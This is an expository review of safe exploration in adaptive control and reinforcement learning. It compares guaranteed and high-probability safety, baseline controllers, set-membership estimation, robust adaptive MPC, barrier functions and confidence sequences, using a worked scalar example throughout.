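# Safe exploration in adaptive control: guaranteed safety, high-probability safety and the known baseline controller

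## Controlling a system while still learning how it behaves

Safe exploration means learning how a system behaves by operating it, without breaking a safety limit. Engineers face this problem whenever they have to run a controller before they have an accurate model of the system, such as an aircraft that responds differently at each speed and altitude, a robot carrying a load of unknown weight, or a gas turbine that starts to hum at high output. Two fields have studied it, with little contact for most of their history. Adaptive control, which took shape around aircraft autopilots in the 1950s, designs controllers that adjust their own settings while they run. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019) observed in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* that both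 fields have the same objective, which is to start with some controller or model and refine it by collecting data, often during operation.

### States, inputs and feedback

The state of a system, written x(t), is the set of numbers that describe it at time t, such as position and speed. The input u(t) is whatever the controller can set. The disturbance w(t) covers the pushes that nobody chooses, such as gusts of wind. The dynamics are the rule that turns these three into the next state:

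x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)).

A controller is a rule for choosing the input u(t) from what the sensors have recorded. When the choice depends on the measured state, the system has feedback. RL researchers say "policy" for controller and "action" for input, and they usually write the dynamics as probabilities for the next state. Engineers minimise a cost, while RL researchers maximise a reward. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review that brings the two vocabularies together, shows that one converts into the other with a minus sign and a discount factor.

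A system is stable, roughly, if its state stays bounded when the disturbances are bounded. Stability is a weaker requirement than safety, because a system whose state stays bounded can still enter particular states that a safety limit forbids.

A system with one number as its state is enough to show the difficulty. Let

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where w never exceeds 0.1 in size and the state must stay between −1 and 1. That interval is the safe set. The designer knows only that a is a fixed number between 0.8 and 1.6; this range is the uncertainty set, the collection of dynamics that nobody has yet ruled out. It straddles a dividing line. If a is below 1 the state shrinks by itself, and if a is above 1 it grows. Take a = 1.6, a start at x = 0.1, a steady disturbance of 0.1 and no input. The state runs through 0.26, 0.52, 0.93 and 1.58, and so leaves the safe set at the fourth step.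 A designer who hoped to learn a by watching the system run on its own would not have long to watch.

Under the feedback rule u(t) = −1.2·x(t), the next state is (a − 1.2)·x(t) + w(t). Since a − 1.2 lies between −0.4 and 0.4, a system that starts anywhere in the safe set has a state no larger than 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 one step later. This holds for every a in the range and every allowed disturbance, so the designer can verify it before collecting any data. Such a rule is called a baseline controller because the designer knows from the outset that it is safe, though it may perform poorly. The safe set is also an invariant set under this rule, which means a system that starts inside it never leaves. A stabilising controller doesn't always keep the system in the safe set. For example, under u(t) = −0.65·x(t) with a = 1.6, the state is multiplied by 0.95 at each step before the disturbance acts, so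 the rule is stabilising, but a steady push of 0.1 would carry the state towards 2, well past the limit.

If the baseline controller is already safe, the reason to learn is to improve performance. Suppose the loss at each step is x², and the disturbances are independent and average to zero. A designer who knew a would set u(t) = −a·x(t), which cancels everything except the latest disturbance. The baseline does the same when a = 1.2, but at either end of a's range its average loss per step stays about 19% higher. Regret is the total loss a controller has incurred minus what the best controller in some comparison class would have incurred. A controller that never learns has regret proportional to time, while a successful learner's regret grows more slowly, so its average regret per step goes to zero.

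A learner's regret depends on what it is compared with. Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, give the usual definition from online learning, which compares the learner with the single best fixed parameter in hindsight. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, compares it with a "safe oracle", a controller that is designed with full knowledge of the true dynamics but must also obey the safety limits. If the oracle could break those limits, the learner would incur regret simply for obeying them.

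Low regret is also no evidence of safety, because regret is a sum, and one excursion past the limit adds little to a total over ten thousand good steps. Gibson and Acharya trace this to different assumptions in the two fields. Analyses of online learning commonly assume that the signals stay bounded and then study the accumulated loss. In adaptive control, boundedness is the first thing to prove, because the controller's estimates affect the states it will see next. The second classical aim is for the tracking error to go to zero over time. Neither boundedness nor convergence, as usually stated, limits how far the state may swing in the meantime.

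### Why learning needs varied inputs

In the example, each step gives some information about a, but good control makes that information less precise by keeping the state near zero. The designer can compute x(t+1) − u(t), which equals a·x(t) + w(t), and divide by x(t) to confine a to an interval of width 0.2/|x(t)|. When the state is 1, the interval is 0.2 wide, a quarter of the original range. Under the baseline, the state settles to within about 0.17 of zero, where the interval is at least about 1.2 wide. This is wider than the original range, so the observation may not rule out any values of a.

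The remedy is to add a probing input to the baseline controller's input. Since the baseline alone keeps the next state within 0.5, adding a probe of up to 0.5 in either direction keeps it within 1, and the designer can repeat the probe at every step. A probe of 0.5 applied at x = 0 moves the state to between 0.4 and 0.6, and after one more step the designer knows a to within an interval at most 0.5 wide. The same probe is dangerous without feedback. If a is 1.6, the state is 0.2 and the disturbance pushes in the same direction as the probe, the state moves to 0.92. With no correcting input, the next state is then at least 1.37, whatever the disturbance.

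Engineers call this variation excitation, and they call a signal persistently exciting when it stays varied enough to determine every unknown parameter. Feedback alone may not provide enough excitation, even when the state moves a good deal. Suppose the strength of the input is also unknown, so the dynamics contain b·u(t) instead of u(t). Under u = −1.2x, the data depend on a and b only through the combination a − 1.2b. A system with a = 1.2 and b = 1 would therefore produce the same data as one with a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, however long the experiment ran. Adding a probing signal that does not depend on the state makes it possible to tell the two systems apart.

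A controller can do its job without resolving such ambiguities. Gibson and Acharya prove this for a simple regression problem, in which gradient descent with a suitably scaled step drives the prediction error to zero, but the parameter estimates need not approach the true values unless the signals are persistently exciting. This is one reason adaptive control has been able to treat learning as secondary. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) write in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* that much of the field looks for a stable solution first, then tries to estimate the unknown parameters, and optimises last. They credit Feldbaum with identifying the underlying conflict, which he described in 1960 as "dual control". An input has to probe the system to identify it but also be cautious enough to keep it under control, and too much of either interferes with the other. RL researchers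 call this conflict exploration versus exploitation.

Probing a system with persistently exciting inputs is dangerous when engineers understand its dynamics poorly, because the inputs can produce responses that nobody predicted. Liu and Khosravi (2026), in *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design*, list the results as violated constraints, unsafe transients, degraded reliability and damaged components. Adaptation carries risks even without a deliberate probe. Early adaptive controllers tuned themselves by heuristics, and in 1967 an experimental X-15 aircraft crashed while flying with one. According to Gibson and Acharya, decades of work on robust adaptive control followed, much of it on keeping signals bounded when the model is wrong in ways the designer did not foresee.

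### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers may mean different things when they call a method safe, and much of the apparent disagreement in the literature disappears once they state exactly what they require.

Guaranteed safety is the strictest requirement. The state must stay in the safe set at every step, under every dynamics in the uncertainty set and every disturbance within its stated bound. The baseline with a probe of up to 0.5 meets this requirement, but the guarantee holds only if the uncertainty set and the disturbance bound are correct. If the disturbance could reach 0.2, a state at the edge of the safe set could end up at 1.1 after a full probe. A normally distributed disturbance has no bound, so in the example no controller could rule out a violation.

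High-probability safety requires the state to stay in the safe set over the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses a small δ such as 1%. Saligrama's definition adds that the bound must hold under every model that is plausible at the start, since someone has to certify the controller before anyone knows which model is true. Hard safety is the special case δ = 0. The risk of leaving the safe set can come from disturbances, and also from the uncertainty set, which may miss the true dynamics if the designer estimated it from noisy data.

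The most common safety constraint in RL is an expected-cost constraint. The designer assigns a safety cost to each step, such as 1 for every step outside the safe set, and requires that the average total per run not exceed a limit d. Brunke and colleagues place this constraint in the lowest of their three levels of safety, where the method only encourages the system to respect its limits. This ranking makes sense because, with d = 1, a policy can stay inside the safe set for 99 runs, spend 100 steps outside it in the hundredth, and still meet the constraint. *SteinGate* (2026) raises the same objection, that a policy can balance rare catastrophes against many safe runs, and proposes constraints aimed at the worst outcomes. Limiting an average is reasonable for harms that accumulate, such as wear or fuel use, but not for a crash.

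Of the two probabilistic requirements, a limit on expected cost can imply a limit on the chance of violation, but not the reverse. If the cost counts the steps outside the safe set, the chance of at least one such step cannot exceed their expected number, so keeping the expected number below 0.01 keeps the chance of any violation below 1%. A low chance of violation does not guarantee an equally low expected number, because a run that leaves the safe set may stay outside it for a long time and push the average far above the chance of failure. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a well-chosen cost can imply the probabilistic constraint, but the two formulations are not equivalent.

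A safety guarantee that holds "with high probability" may cover only average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm selects during learning meets the expected-cost limit. This is useful because many constrained RL methods offer no such assurance until training is over. But the guarantee covers only each policy's average cost, and according to the paper's appendix, an individual trajectory may still exceed the limit.

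### Risk per step and risk per run

A small chance of failure at each step can add up to a large chance over a whole run. Suppose a controller has a 0.1% chance of violating a limit at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the steps are not independent, the risk for the run could be as low as 0.1%, because violations that all stem from one wrong model may occur together, or as high as 100%, if no run can have more than one violation.

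Brunke and colleagues, like many authors in control, write their probabilistic constraint for each time step. This is often the form an optimiser can handle, but it does not directly bound the risk over the whole run. The usual way to get that bound is to add up the risks at each step, since the chance that any of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. A designer who wants a risk of at most 5% over 1,000 steps can thus allow 0.005% at each. For a run with no fixed end, the allowances have to shrink. Liu and Khosravi tighten theirs each time the controller updates its estimates, so that the total stays finite. For example, an allowance of 2.5% for the first update, halved at each later one, would never add up to more than 5%. The constraint therefore grows stricter over time, and the controller can keep meeting it only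 if the data reduce the uncertainty quickly enough.

The strength of a safety guarantee also depends on the period it covers. The constraint that Mestres and colleagues use for collisions covers one episode, such as a single flight of a drone through a set of waypoints. Given a safe starting policy, their theorem bounds, with high probability, how far any policy used in training can exceed that limit. But training consists of many episodes, and if each of 1,000 episodes carries a 1% chance of a collision, the expected number of collisions is ten. Collisions do no damage in a simulator, where Mestres and colleagues trained their policies before transferring them to a humanoid robot and a drone. If a physical machine has to survive its own training, the guarantee needs to cover the entire learning period.

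### Where the term comes from

The phrase "safe exploration" comes from reinforcement learning. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008), an early paper written largely at Siemens, aimed to define the problem for industrial plants, where random trial and error could wreck the equipment. It defined a transition as fatal if its reward fell below a safety threshold, and a state as supercritical if no policy could guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from that state.

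Their simulated gas turbine shows why the second definition is necessary. The controller can change the fuel setting by only 0.05 per step, and at each step the humming in the combustion chamber is multiplied by twice the new setting, so it grows whenever fuel is above 0.5. At a fuel setting of 0.9 and a humming level of 1, the reward is 3.2, far above the fatal threshold of −1, but the turbine can no longer be saved. Even if the controller cuts fuel at every step, the humming reaches 8.9 by the sixth step and the reward drops to about −1.7. So besides being safe at present, the system has to stay within the recoverable set, the states from which a known controller can bring it back without breaking a limit.

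Hans and colleagues already relied on such a controller, which they called a backup policy. They noted that an existing plant often has a basic controller that can serve if it acts safely; otherwise the algorithm would have to learn one from data. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined an exploring policy as safe if, whenever the operator recalls the system, some return policy can bring it home with at least a chosen probability. They objected to standard exploration algorithms, which assumed that every state is reachable from every other and so any mistake is reversible, because most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) requires a safe baseline policy and assumes that it is suboptimal, since otherwise there would be no point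 in learning. In 2016 AI safety researchers adopted the term "safe exploration" for one of the standing problems in their own field, and it has had a wider audience since.

### Where the positions part

In the running example, the range of a is narrow, the disturbance has a known bound, one simple rule is safe for the whole range, and the designer can repeat an informative probe as often as necessary. Real problems tend to lack at least one of these conveniences, and researchers disagree about which of them a method may fairly assume.

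If a could lie anywhere between 0.8 and 2.8, the possible next states from x = 1 would span an interval 2.2 wide. The safe set is only 2 wide, so no input could be safe in every case. A designer can respond by keeping the state away from the edge of the safe set, looking for better prior knowledge, or accepting a stated risk. Those who insist on guaranteed safety think an engineer should be able to defend a bound on the unknown. Others reply that noise seldom comes with a bound, and that it is more honest to use a probability estimated from data.

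Methods that guarantee safety and methods that provide it with high probability both commonly rely on a known baseline controller. Liu and Khosravi object that safe learning methods often need safe trajectories, controllers or final safe regions in advance, which may be hard to obtain. Their own method needs none of these, but it assumes that the unknown system is already stable and that the designer can describe the unknown parameters by a probability distribution. Whether such an assumption is weaker than requiring a known safe controller, or is the same knowledge in another form, depends on the system. Assuming stability is a minor requirement for a chemical process that settles when left alone, but the assumption is false for a helicopter.

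Saligrama raises the concern that, even where a safe controller exists, the learning controller may run out of safe experiments before it has learned what it needs to know. This could happen if an informative experiment permanently uses up some of the safety margin. Many analyses assume instead that the safe inputs are varied enough to reveal the dynamics, so that caution slows learning without stopping it.

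## The case for safety under every possible system

Guaranteed safety allows a learning controller to take an action only if the action is safe under every model that hasn't been ruled out. The argument for this rule starts with irreversible accidents. A controller that performs badly can improve with more learning, but not if it has crashed the aircraft it was flying. A small probability of failure is useful to the owner of a thousand machines, who can expect to lose ten of them at a risk of 1% each and can budget for the loss. Someone with a single machine can't spread the risk this way, and the low probability doesn't protect them if that machine is lost.

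The rule also prevents designers from acting on a best guess. In the running example, a lies between 0.8 and 1.6. A designer who guessed that a = 0.8 would see no need for feedback, because the state would settle within 0.5 of zero without it. But if a is 1.6, leaving out the feedback can take the state from 0.1 to beyond the limit in four steps, as in the earlier calculation. The designer can easily prepare for both values here, since one feedback rule is safe for the whole range.

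Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* that safety cannot be guaranteed without some prior knowledge of the dynamics. So this position also rests on an assumption, that the true system lies in the uncertainty set. It is appealing because once an engineer has justified the set and the disturbance bound on physical grounds, the rest follows by proof.

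### How one safe experiment makes others safe

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest statement of the idea. The system follows x(t+1) = f(x(t)), where f is unknown and there is no control input. The learner chooses a starting point, observes the system for T steps, then chooses another starting point.

Two sets describe what the learner knows. The uncertainty set U_k contains the dynamics that fit both the prior knowledge and the first k trajectories. The safe starting set S_k contains the points from which every dynamics in U_k would keep the state within its limits for T steps. The learner may start only from points in S_k. A new trajectory can remove dynamics from the uncertainty set but never add any, so the safe starting set can grow but never shrink. Learning succeeds when the uncertainty set has shrunk to a single system, or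 to systems that differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

In one of their examples, the state is a pair of numbers, each of which must stay between 1 and 3, and the system multiplies the pair by an unknown 2×2 matrix. The designer knows that the diagonal entries lie between 1 and 2 and the other two between 0 and 1. At first only the point (1, 1) is known to be a safe start, because raising either number could push the next state above 3. If the system then moves (1, 1) to (1, 2), the first row of the matrix must be (1, 0). The entries of the second row must add up to 2, but the learner can't yet tell what each one is.

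That is enough to make (2, 1) a safe start. Before the first trial, starting there could have sent the first number to 5. Now the first number will stay at 2 and the second will land between 2 and 3. Where it lands reveals the missing entries, so the learner knows the whole matrix after two trials. A learner that had to choose all its starting points in advance could have safely used only (1, 1) and would never have found the second row.

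### Recovering a linear system in n trials

Ahmadi and colleagues completely solve the one-step problem for linear systems without disturbances. The state is a vector of n numbers, an unknown n×n matrix A determines the dynamics, and linear inequalities describe both the safe set and the uncertainty set. Each starting point has a cost, and the learner looks for the safe one with the lowest cost.

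The next state must be safe for infinitely many matrices, but for each face of the safe set, it is enough to check the matrix that pushes the state furthest towards that face. Finding this matrix means solving a linear programme, that is, maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Every linear programme has a "dual", a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Substituting the duals combines the search for a starting point and the check against every matrix into one linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

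The algorithm solves this programme to find the safe start with the lowest objective value. If that start is not a linear combination of earlier ones, the algorithm runs the trial there. Otherwise the trial would be uninformative, so the algorithm looks for a safe start that is not such a combination and moves the optimal start slightly towards it. After n independent trials, it can compute A by solving a set of linear equations. If more than one matrix remains possible but every safe start is a linear combination of earlier ones, the algorithm stops and reports that safe learning is impossible.

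The proof applies to all methods. A linear system's response to a linear combination of earlier starting points follows from responses the learner has already seen. If every safe start is such a combination, the learner could have calculated the result of each further safe trial beforehand, so neither the uncertainty set nor the safe starting set changes. Since remaining safe for one step is the weakest requirement, the conclusion also holds for every longer horizon.

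When safe learning is possible, n trials are enough. If the true matrix lies in the interior of the uncertainty set, any method, safe or not, needs at least n trials, so the safety requirement adds none. It does restrict which trials the learner can choose. In each of 100 randomly generated four-dimensional problems, the algorithm recovered the system in four trials. Its average total cost was −1.22, where lower is better, compared with −0.77 for a method that chose its starting points in advance. A lower bound computed from the true matrix averaged −3.18, though perhaps no safe learner can reach it.

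The absence of disturbances makes the result stronger. If the safe set surrounds zero and the uncertainty set is bounded, any start close enough to zero is safe for one step, whatever its direction. A tiny movement is then as informative as a large one, but it would reveal almost nothing if there were disturbances. When disturbances have a known bound, Ahmadi and colleagues can still compute exactly which starts are safe for one step, and they extend this to systems with a bounded nonlinear part. However, they can no longer guarantee finding the exact dynamics in n trials.

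### Staying safe for longer than one step

A start that is safe for one step may lead to an unsafe state on the second. In the running example with no input, every start up to about 0.56 is safe for one step. But from 0.5, the state can reach 0.9, which is allowed, and then 1.54, which isn't. One-step learning therefore requires someone to stop the system after each step and move it to a new point the learner chooses. That may be feasible for a robot arm on a bench but not for an aircraft in flight.

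When the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid, Ahmadi and colleagues give an exact description of the starting points that are safe for two steps, using semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices. Half as many trajectories, n/2 rounded up, are then usually enough, because each one shows the response to both the starting point and the state that follows. This result requires a safe starting set with some volume, and it fails for a few exceptional matrices. For example, the identity matrix leaves the state where it is, so the second step adds no information. Ahmadi and colleagues do not expect an exact and efficient description for three steps or more.

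Deciding whether a system stays safe forever from a given starting state is NP-hard, even when the matrix is known. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore compute a smaller set of starting states that they can prove safe. For each matrix not yet ruled out, their method finds an ellipsoid that lies inside the safe set and that the system never leaves once inside. It accepts a starting state only if it lies in all of these ellipsoids. A single random starting state from this smaller set then almost always reveals the dynamics within n steps.

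This works only if every matrix in the uncertainty set is stable, so that the state shrinks towards zero in the long run whichever matrix is the true one. The assumption is hard to avoid. If the safe set is bounded and even one candidate matrix makes some states grow without limit, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the set of starting states that are safe forever has zero volume, so the slightest error in placing the system could make it unsafe. Where the assumption holds, long-run safety adds little to the cost of learning. In 100 random two-dimensional problems, the average cost was 2.02 with unlimited safety and 1.95 with two-step safety. One-step learning averaged 3.53 because it needed two starts.

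### Learning a set instead of a best estimate

With disturbances, the true dynamics no longer reproduce the data exactly, so the learner has to keep every model that could have produced the data under some allowed disturbance. Engineers call this set-membership estimation. *Robust adaptive model predictive control with persistent excitation conditions* (2022) calls the parameter values that remain after a measurement "unfalsified".

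Suppose that in the running example a = 1.3, the state is 0.5 and the disturbance happens to be zero. Subtracting the input from the next state, as before, leaves 0.65, so 0.5a must lie between 0.55 and 0.75. This narrows the interval for a from [0.8, 1.6] to [1.1, 1.5], half its original width.

If the state returns to 0.5 and the disturbance is zero again, the controller learns nothing new. If the disturbance is 0.06 instead, the measurement puts a between 1.22 and 1.62, narrowing the set to [1.22, 1.5]. A disturbance at its limit of 0.1 would rule out every value below 1.3. The set shrinks most when the disturbance is close to its bound, unlike an average, which becomes more accurate as errors cancel out.

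*Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) describes an earlier result that the set of possible parameter values converges to the true value with probability 1 if the disturbance bound is tight, the input is persistently exciting, and the estimator keeps the exact set. The exact set can become arbitrarily complicated as data accumulate, so the paper proves the same convergence for simpler sets of fixed complexity. A loose bound reduces precision but not safety. If the disturbance never exceeds 0.05 but the designer allows for 0.1, measurements taken at a state of 0.5 can't narrow the interval for the parameter a below a width of 0.2. A bound that is too small is more serious, because it can cause the set to exclude the true value.

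If the parameters drift slowly, the method needs only a small change. In *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control*, Köhler, Andina and colleagues (2019) widen the range of parameter values consistent with each old measurement by the most that the parameters could have moved since. If the parameter *a* could change by 0.01 per step, a measurement from ten steps ago that originally fixed it to within 0.2 would now fix it to within 0.3.

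### Planning for every model that remains

Model predictive control (MPC) is a standard method for systems with safety limits. At every step, the controller computes the best sequence of inputs for a fixed number of steps ahead, applies only the first one, and plans again from the new state. Robust adaptive MPC makes each plan safe for every model not yet ruled out and updates the set of models between plans.

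At each step, the scheme of Köhler and colleagues first uses a measurement to shrink the uncertainty set. It then predicts a "tube", a series of regions that contain the future state under every remaining model and every allowed disturbance. The whole tube must stay within the limits, so the scheme keeps its centre some distance inside them, which engineers call tightening the constraints.

In the running example, a controller can aim for a target m by setting u = m − 1.2x. The next state then misses the target by at most 0.4|x| + 0.1, so from x = 1 the highest target that is safe for every model is 0.5. Once the interval for a has narrowed to [1.1, 1.5], the controller can use u = m − 1.3x. The largest miss falls to 0.2|x| + 0.1, and the highest safe target from x = 1 rises to 0.7.

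A plan of limited length can satisfy every constraint and still end in a state from which no controller can keep the system safe, as with the gas turbine of Hans and colleagues. Köhler and colleagues rule this out by requiring each plan to end in an invariant set, where a fixed feedback law would keep the system safe indefinitely. The plan can still be ambitious before it reaches that set.

The same requirement guarantees that a safe plan exists at the next step. The controller can take its previous plan, drop the input it has just applied, and add one step of the fixed feedback law at the end. The new state lies inside the old tube and the uncertainty set has not grown, so the tube around the revised plan fits inside the old one. Köhler and colleagues prove that if the controller finds a plan at time zero, it will find one at every later step and never break a limit. The proof requires each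 updated uncertainty set to lie inside the previous one and keep the same shape. They use hypercubes, which usually include some models that the data have already ruled out.

Guaranteeing safety doesn't require worst-case assumptions about performance. Köhler and colleagues use the full set of models to check the limits, but they predict the cost with a single best estimate. If the estimate is poor, the controller performs worse but stays safe. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Worst-Case Cost* (2019) is more cautious and makes the cost robust to model uncertainty as well.

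Computing time is a practical obstacle. *Robust MPC with recursive model update* (Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer, 2019) had already combined set-membership estimation with tubes for general linear systems, and its tubes are more precise than those of Köhler and colleagues. When Köhler and colleagues compared the two methods on a mass attached to a spring of uncertain stiffness, the more precise one needed 18,173 optimisation variables for a 14-step plan, while theirs needed 30 but produced a tube about 16% wider. Updating the uncertainty set during operation made the mass follow its target clearly better than using the same controller with a fixed set, and added only about 2% to the computing time.

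### Barrier functions for nonlinear systems

Planning many steps ahead takes a lot of computation when the dynamics are nonlinear. A control barrier function lets the controller check only the present moment. This function, h(x), is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The controller must choose inputs that keep h from falling too fast, for example no faster than 10h per second. This limit shrinks to zero as the state nears the edge, so the state can approach the edge but not cross it.

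The check depends on the dynamics, which are only partly known. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents a method that adjusts the parameter estimates during operation. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) states that this method never allows h to decrease, so the system can't move closer to the edge than it already is. A modified version relaxes this restriction but can make the input switch rapidly back and forth.

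Lopez and colleagues instead keep the state a margin away from the edge. With one unknown parameter, the margin in h is e²/(2γ), where e is the largest error the uncertainty set allows and γ is the speed of adaptation. Halving e cuts the margin to a quarter. Raising γ would also shrink it, but very fast adaptation causes well-known problems in practice. They prefer to reduce e with set-membership estimation, and they prove that the system stays safe while the margin shrinks.

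They tested the method in a simulation of an aircraft flying half a loop, with a pitch-rate limit of 50 degrees per second and two uncertain aerodynamic coefficients. During the manoeuvre, the data narrowed the ranges of the coefficients by 63% and 90.5%, and the aircraft reached 97.9% of the pitch-rate limit. Their theorems cover unknown parameters but not external disturbances such as gusts, which they leave to future work.

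### Where these methods already contain a safe controller

Each of these methods relies on something close to a baseline controller, whether or not it is called that. In the scheme of Köhler and colleagues, this is the fixed feedback law, which has to stabilise every model in the initial uncertainty set and keep the system safe in the region where plans end. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes a single law that stabilises every candidate model as a common assumption in this field. In the method of Lopez and colleagues, the barrier function serves this purpose, since a valid one exists only if some input can keep the system safe at each point, whatever the parameters.

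The learner that chooses only starting points also relies on an existing controller. An earlier paper, *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2020), describes the unknown system as an agent that already has a fixed feedback policy. Its results for unlimited time require the agent with this policy to be stable under every candidate model, so the policy is already a stabilising controller. It is also a baseline controller for every start from which it keeps the state within the limits.

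Dean and colleagues compute the safe controller instead of assuming one is known. They study the constrained linear quadratic regulator, a linear system with a quadratic cost and limits on both state and input. The designer supplies a rough model and a bound on its error. They optimise the closed-loop response, meaning the effect of each past disturbance on the present state and input, because searching directly for a feedback law would be a difficult, non-convex problem. In this form the limits are convex, and the model error magnifies the disturbances.

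In the running example, the baseline u = −1.2x is exact for a = 1.2, and an error of up to 0.4 in a can magnify disturbances by as much as 1/(1 − 0.4), or 5/3. A disturbance of 0.1 and a probe of 0.5 add up to 0.6, which the error can magnify to 1, the safety limit. Dean and colleagues extend this analysis to systems with many states. If their optimisation finds a solution, the resulting controller keeps the true system within its limits, even with bounded random probes added to make the data informative.

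As Li and colleagues note, this method learns offline, so the controller doesn't improve until the experiment is over. The kind of guarantee also changes then, because the initial error bound is a worst-case assumption and the improved one is a statistical estimate. A controller designed from the new bound is therefore safe with high probability.

For linear systems, then, an engineer need not know a baseline controller in advance. If one feedback law works for every system in the uncertainty set, the engineer can often compute it from that set with standard convex optimisation. The main assumption is that the set is small enough for such a law to exist.

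A controller that learns can sometimes guarantee safety even when no fixed linear controller can. Suppose a could lie anywhere between 0.8 and 2.8. No rule of the form u = −kx keeps the state bounded for every value in that range, so a method that needs such a rule could not start. But from a state of 0.5, the input −0.9 keeps the next state within 0.6 of zero for every possible a. Measuring that next state narrows a to an interval 0.4 wide, and a feedback rule designed for the middle of that interval is safe from then on.

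### The charge of over-caution

The usual objection to designing a controller for every possible system is that the least likely ones will determine how it behaves. It may keep an aircraft well below its limits to allow for an aerodynamic coefficient that no real aircraft has. A designer who used probabilities could give such cases little weight.

Defenders reply that this caution is temporary. The controller has to allow for an extreme model only until the data rule it out, which may happen quickly in ordinary operation. In the running example, one measurement raised the highest safe target from 0.5 to 0.7. In the simulation by Lopez and colleagues, the aircraft ended up using nearly all of its permitted pitch rate when the controller updated its uncertainty set, but stayed further from the limit when the controller kept the original set. Each update preserves the guarantee, so the controller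 performs better without giving up safety.

The reply is convincing only when safe operation produces informative data. In a second manoeuvre, the simulated aircraft followed a gentle oscillation, and the range of one coefficient shrank by only 16.5% because the pitch rate did not vary enough. Köhler and colleagues do not design their controller to gather information, so it learns only from the data its ordinary task produces. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* adds an excitation condition to the planning problem, which makes the controller deliberately vary its inputs without violating the limits.

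Sometimes no safe experiment can rule out any more models, and the controller then performs worse permanently because it must stay cautious. For linear systems without disturbances, the algorithm of Ahmadi and colleagues detects when this happens.

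## The case for safety with high probability

Suppose the disturbances in the running example follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, instead of never exceeding 0.1. No controller can then guarantee safety, because the disturbances are unbounded. But under the baseline u = −1.2x, a state that starts at zero never has a standard deviation above 0.11, whatever the value of a, so the safety limit is more than nine standard deviations away. At any given step, the chance that the state is outside the limits is below one in 10^19. A rule requiring safety under every possible disturbance would reject every controller, including this one, so the designer couldn't use it to tell good controllers from bad ones.

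Guaranteed safety can be proved for every disturbance below a chosen cut-off, but the proof doesn't cover larger disturbances. If the cut-off is 0.5, for example, a larger disturbance occurs about once in 1.7 million steps. Those who prefer high-probability safety would rather state that risk and design for it.

A generous cut-off also slows learning. Suppose a = 1.3 and the designer takes 25 measurements of a, returning the state to 0.5 before each one. Set-membership estimation with a bound of 0.5 keeps all values of a that are within 1 of every measurement. Among 25 normal disturbances, the largest in each direction is typically about 0.2, which rules out only values below 0.7 and above 1.9. The designer already knew that a lies between 0.8 and 1.6, so they have learned nothing. The average of the same 25 measurements determines a to within about ±0.10, with 99% confidence. Set-membership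 estimation would need disturbances of 0.45 in both directions to be as precise, and each of these occurs about once in 300,000 steps.

The interval has a 1% chance of missing the true value, which the owner of a single machine may find too high. Lowering that chance to one in a million widens the interval only from ±0.10 to ±0.20, and taking four times as many measurements narrows it back to ±0.10. The interval widens so little because a normal distribution has very thin tails. Data can rarely confirm that the disturbances have such thin tails, since extreme disturbances hardly ever occur.

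### Confidence sets that hold at every time

At a state of 0.5, each measurement gives *a* plus twice the disturbance, so its standard deviation is 0.2. Averaging 25 independent measurements divides this by 5, to 0.04. A normal variable lies within 2.58 standard deviations of its mean 99% of the time, so the 99% interval is ±2.58 × 0.04, or about ±0.10. The values inside the interval form a confidence set, an uncertainty set that contains the true dynamics with a stated probability.

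This calculation is valid only for someone who decided on 25 measurements beforehand and looks at the result once. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that an ordinary confidence interval holds only at a sample size fixed before seeing any data. A learning controller checks the interval after every measurement, and each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. If the measurements never stop, ordinary 99% intervals are certain to exclude the true value eventually. A controller that takes more risk whenever the interval looks favourable is also likely to do so when noise has made the interval wrong.

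The controller therefore needs a sequence of intervals that are all correct at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula for one. If a single measurement has standard deviation s, the interval after t measurements is the average plus or minus

1.7·s·√[(ln ln(2t) + 0.72·ln(10.4/δ)) / t].

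With s = 0.2, δ = 1% and t = 25, the interval is about ±0.17 instead of ±0.10. The extra width lets the designer check the interval at any time and stop, continue or change the controller for any reason. The best bounds of Howard and colleagues stay less than twice as wide as ordinary intervals over five orders of magnitude in time.

Real operation is harder to analyze because the state does not stay at 0.5. It depends on earlier disturbances and on the inputs the controller chose in response to them. The error of the usual least-squares estimate of a is the sum of x(t)·w(t) divided by the sum of x(t)². Textbook intervals treat the states in this fraction as fixed numbers, which they no longer are. But each new disturbance still averages zero whatever happened before, so the numerator is a martingale, a running total with no predictable drift. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized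 Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) proves a bound on how far such a total can stray and uses it to build confidence sets for least-squares estimates in sequential decision problems.

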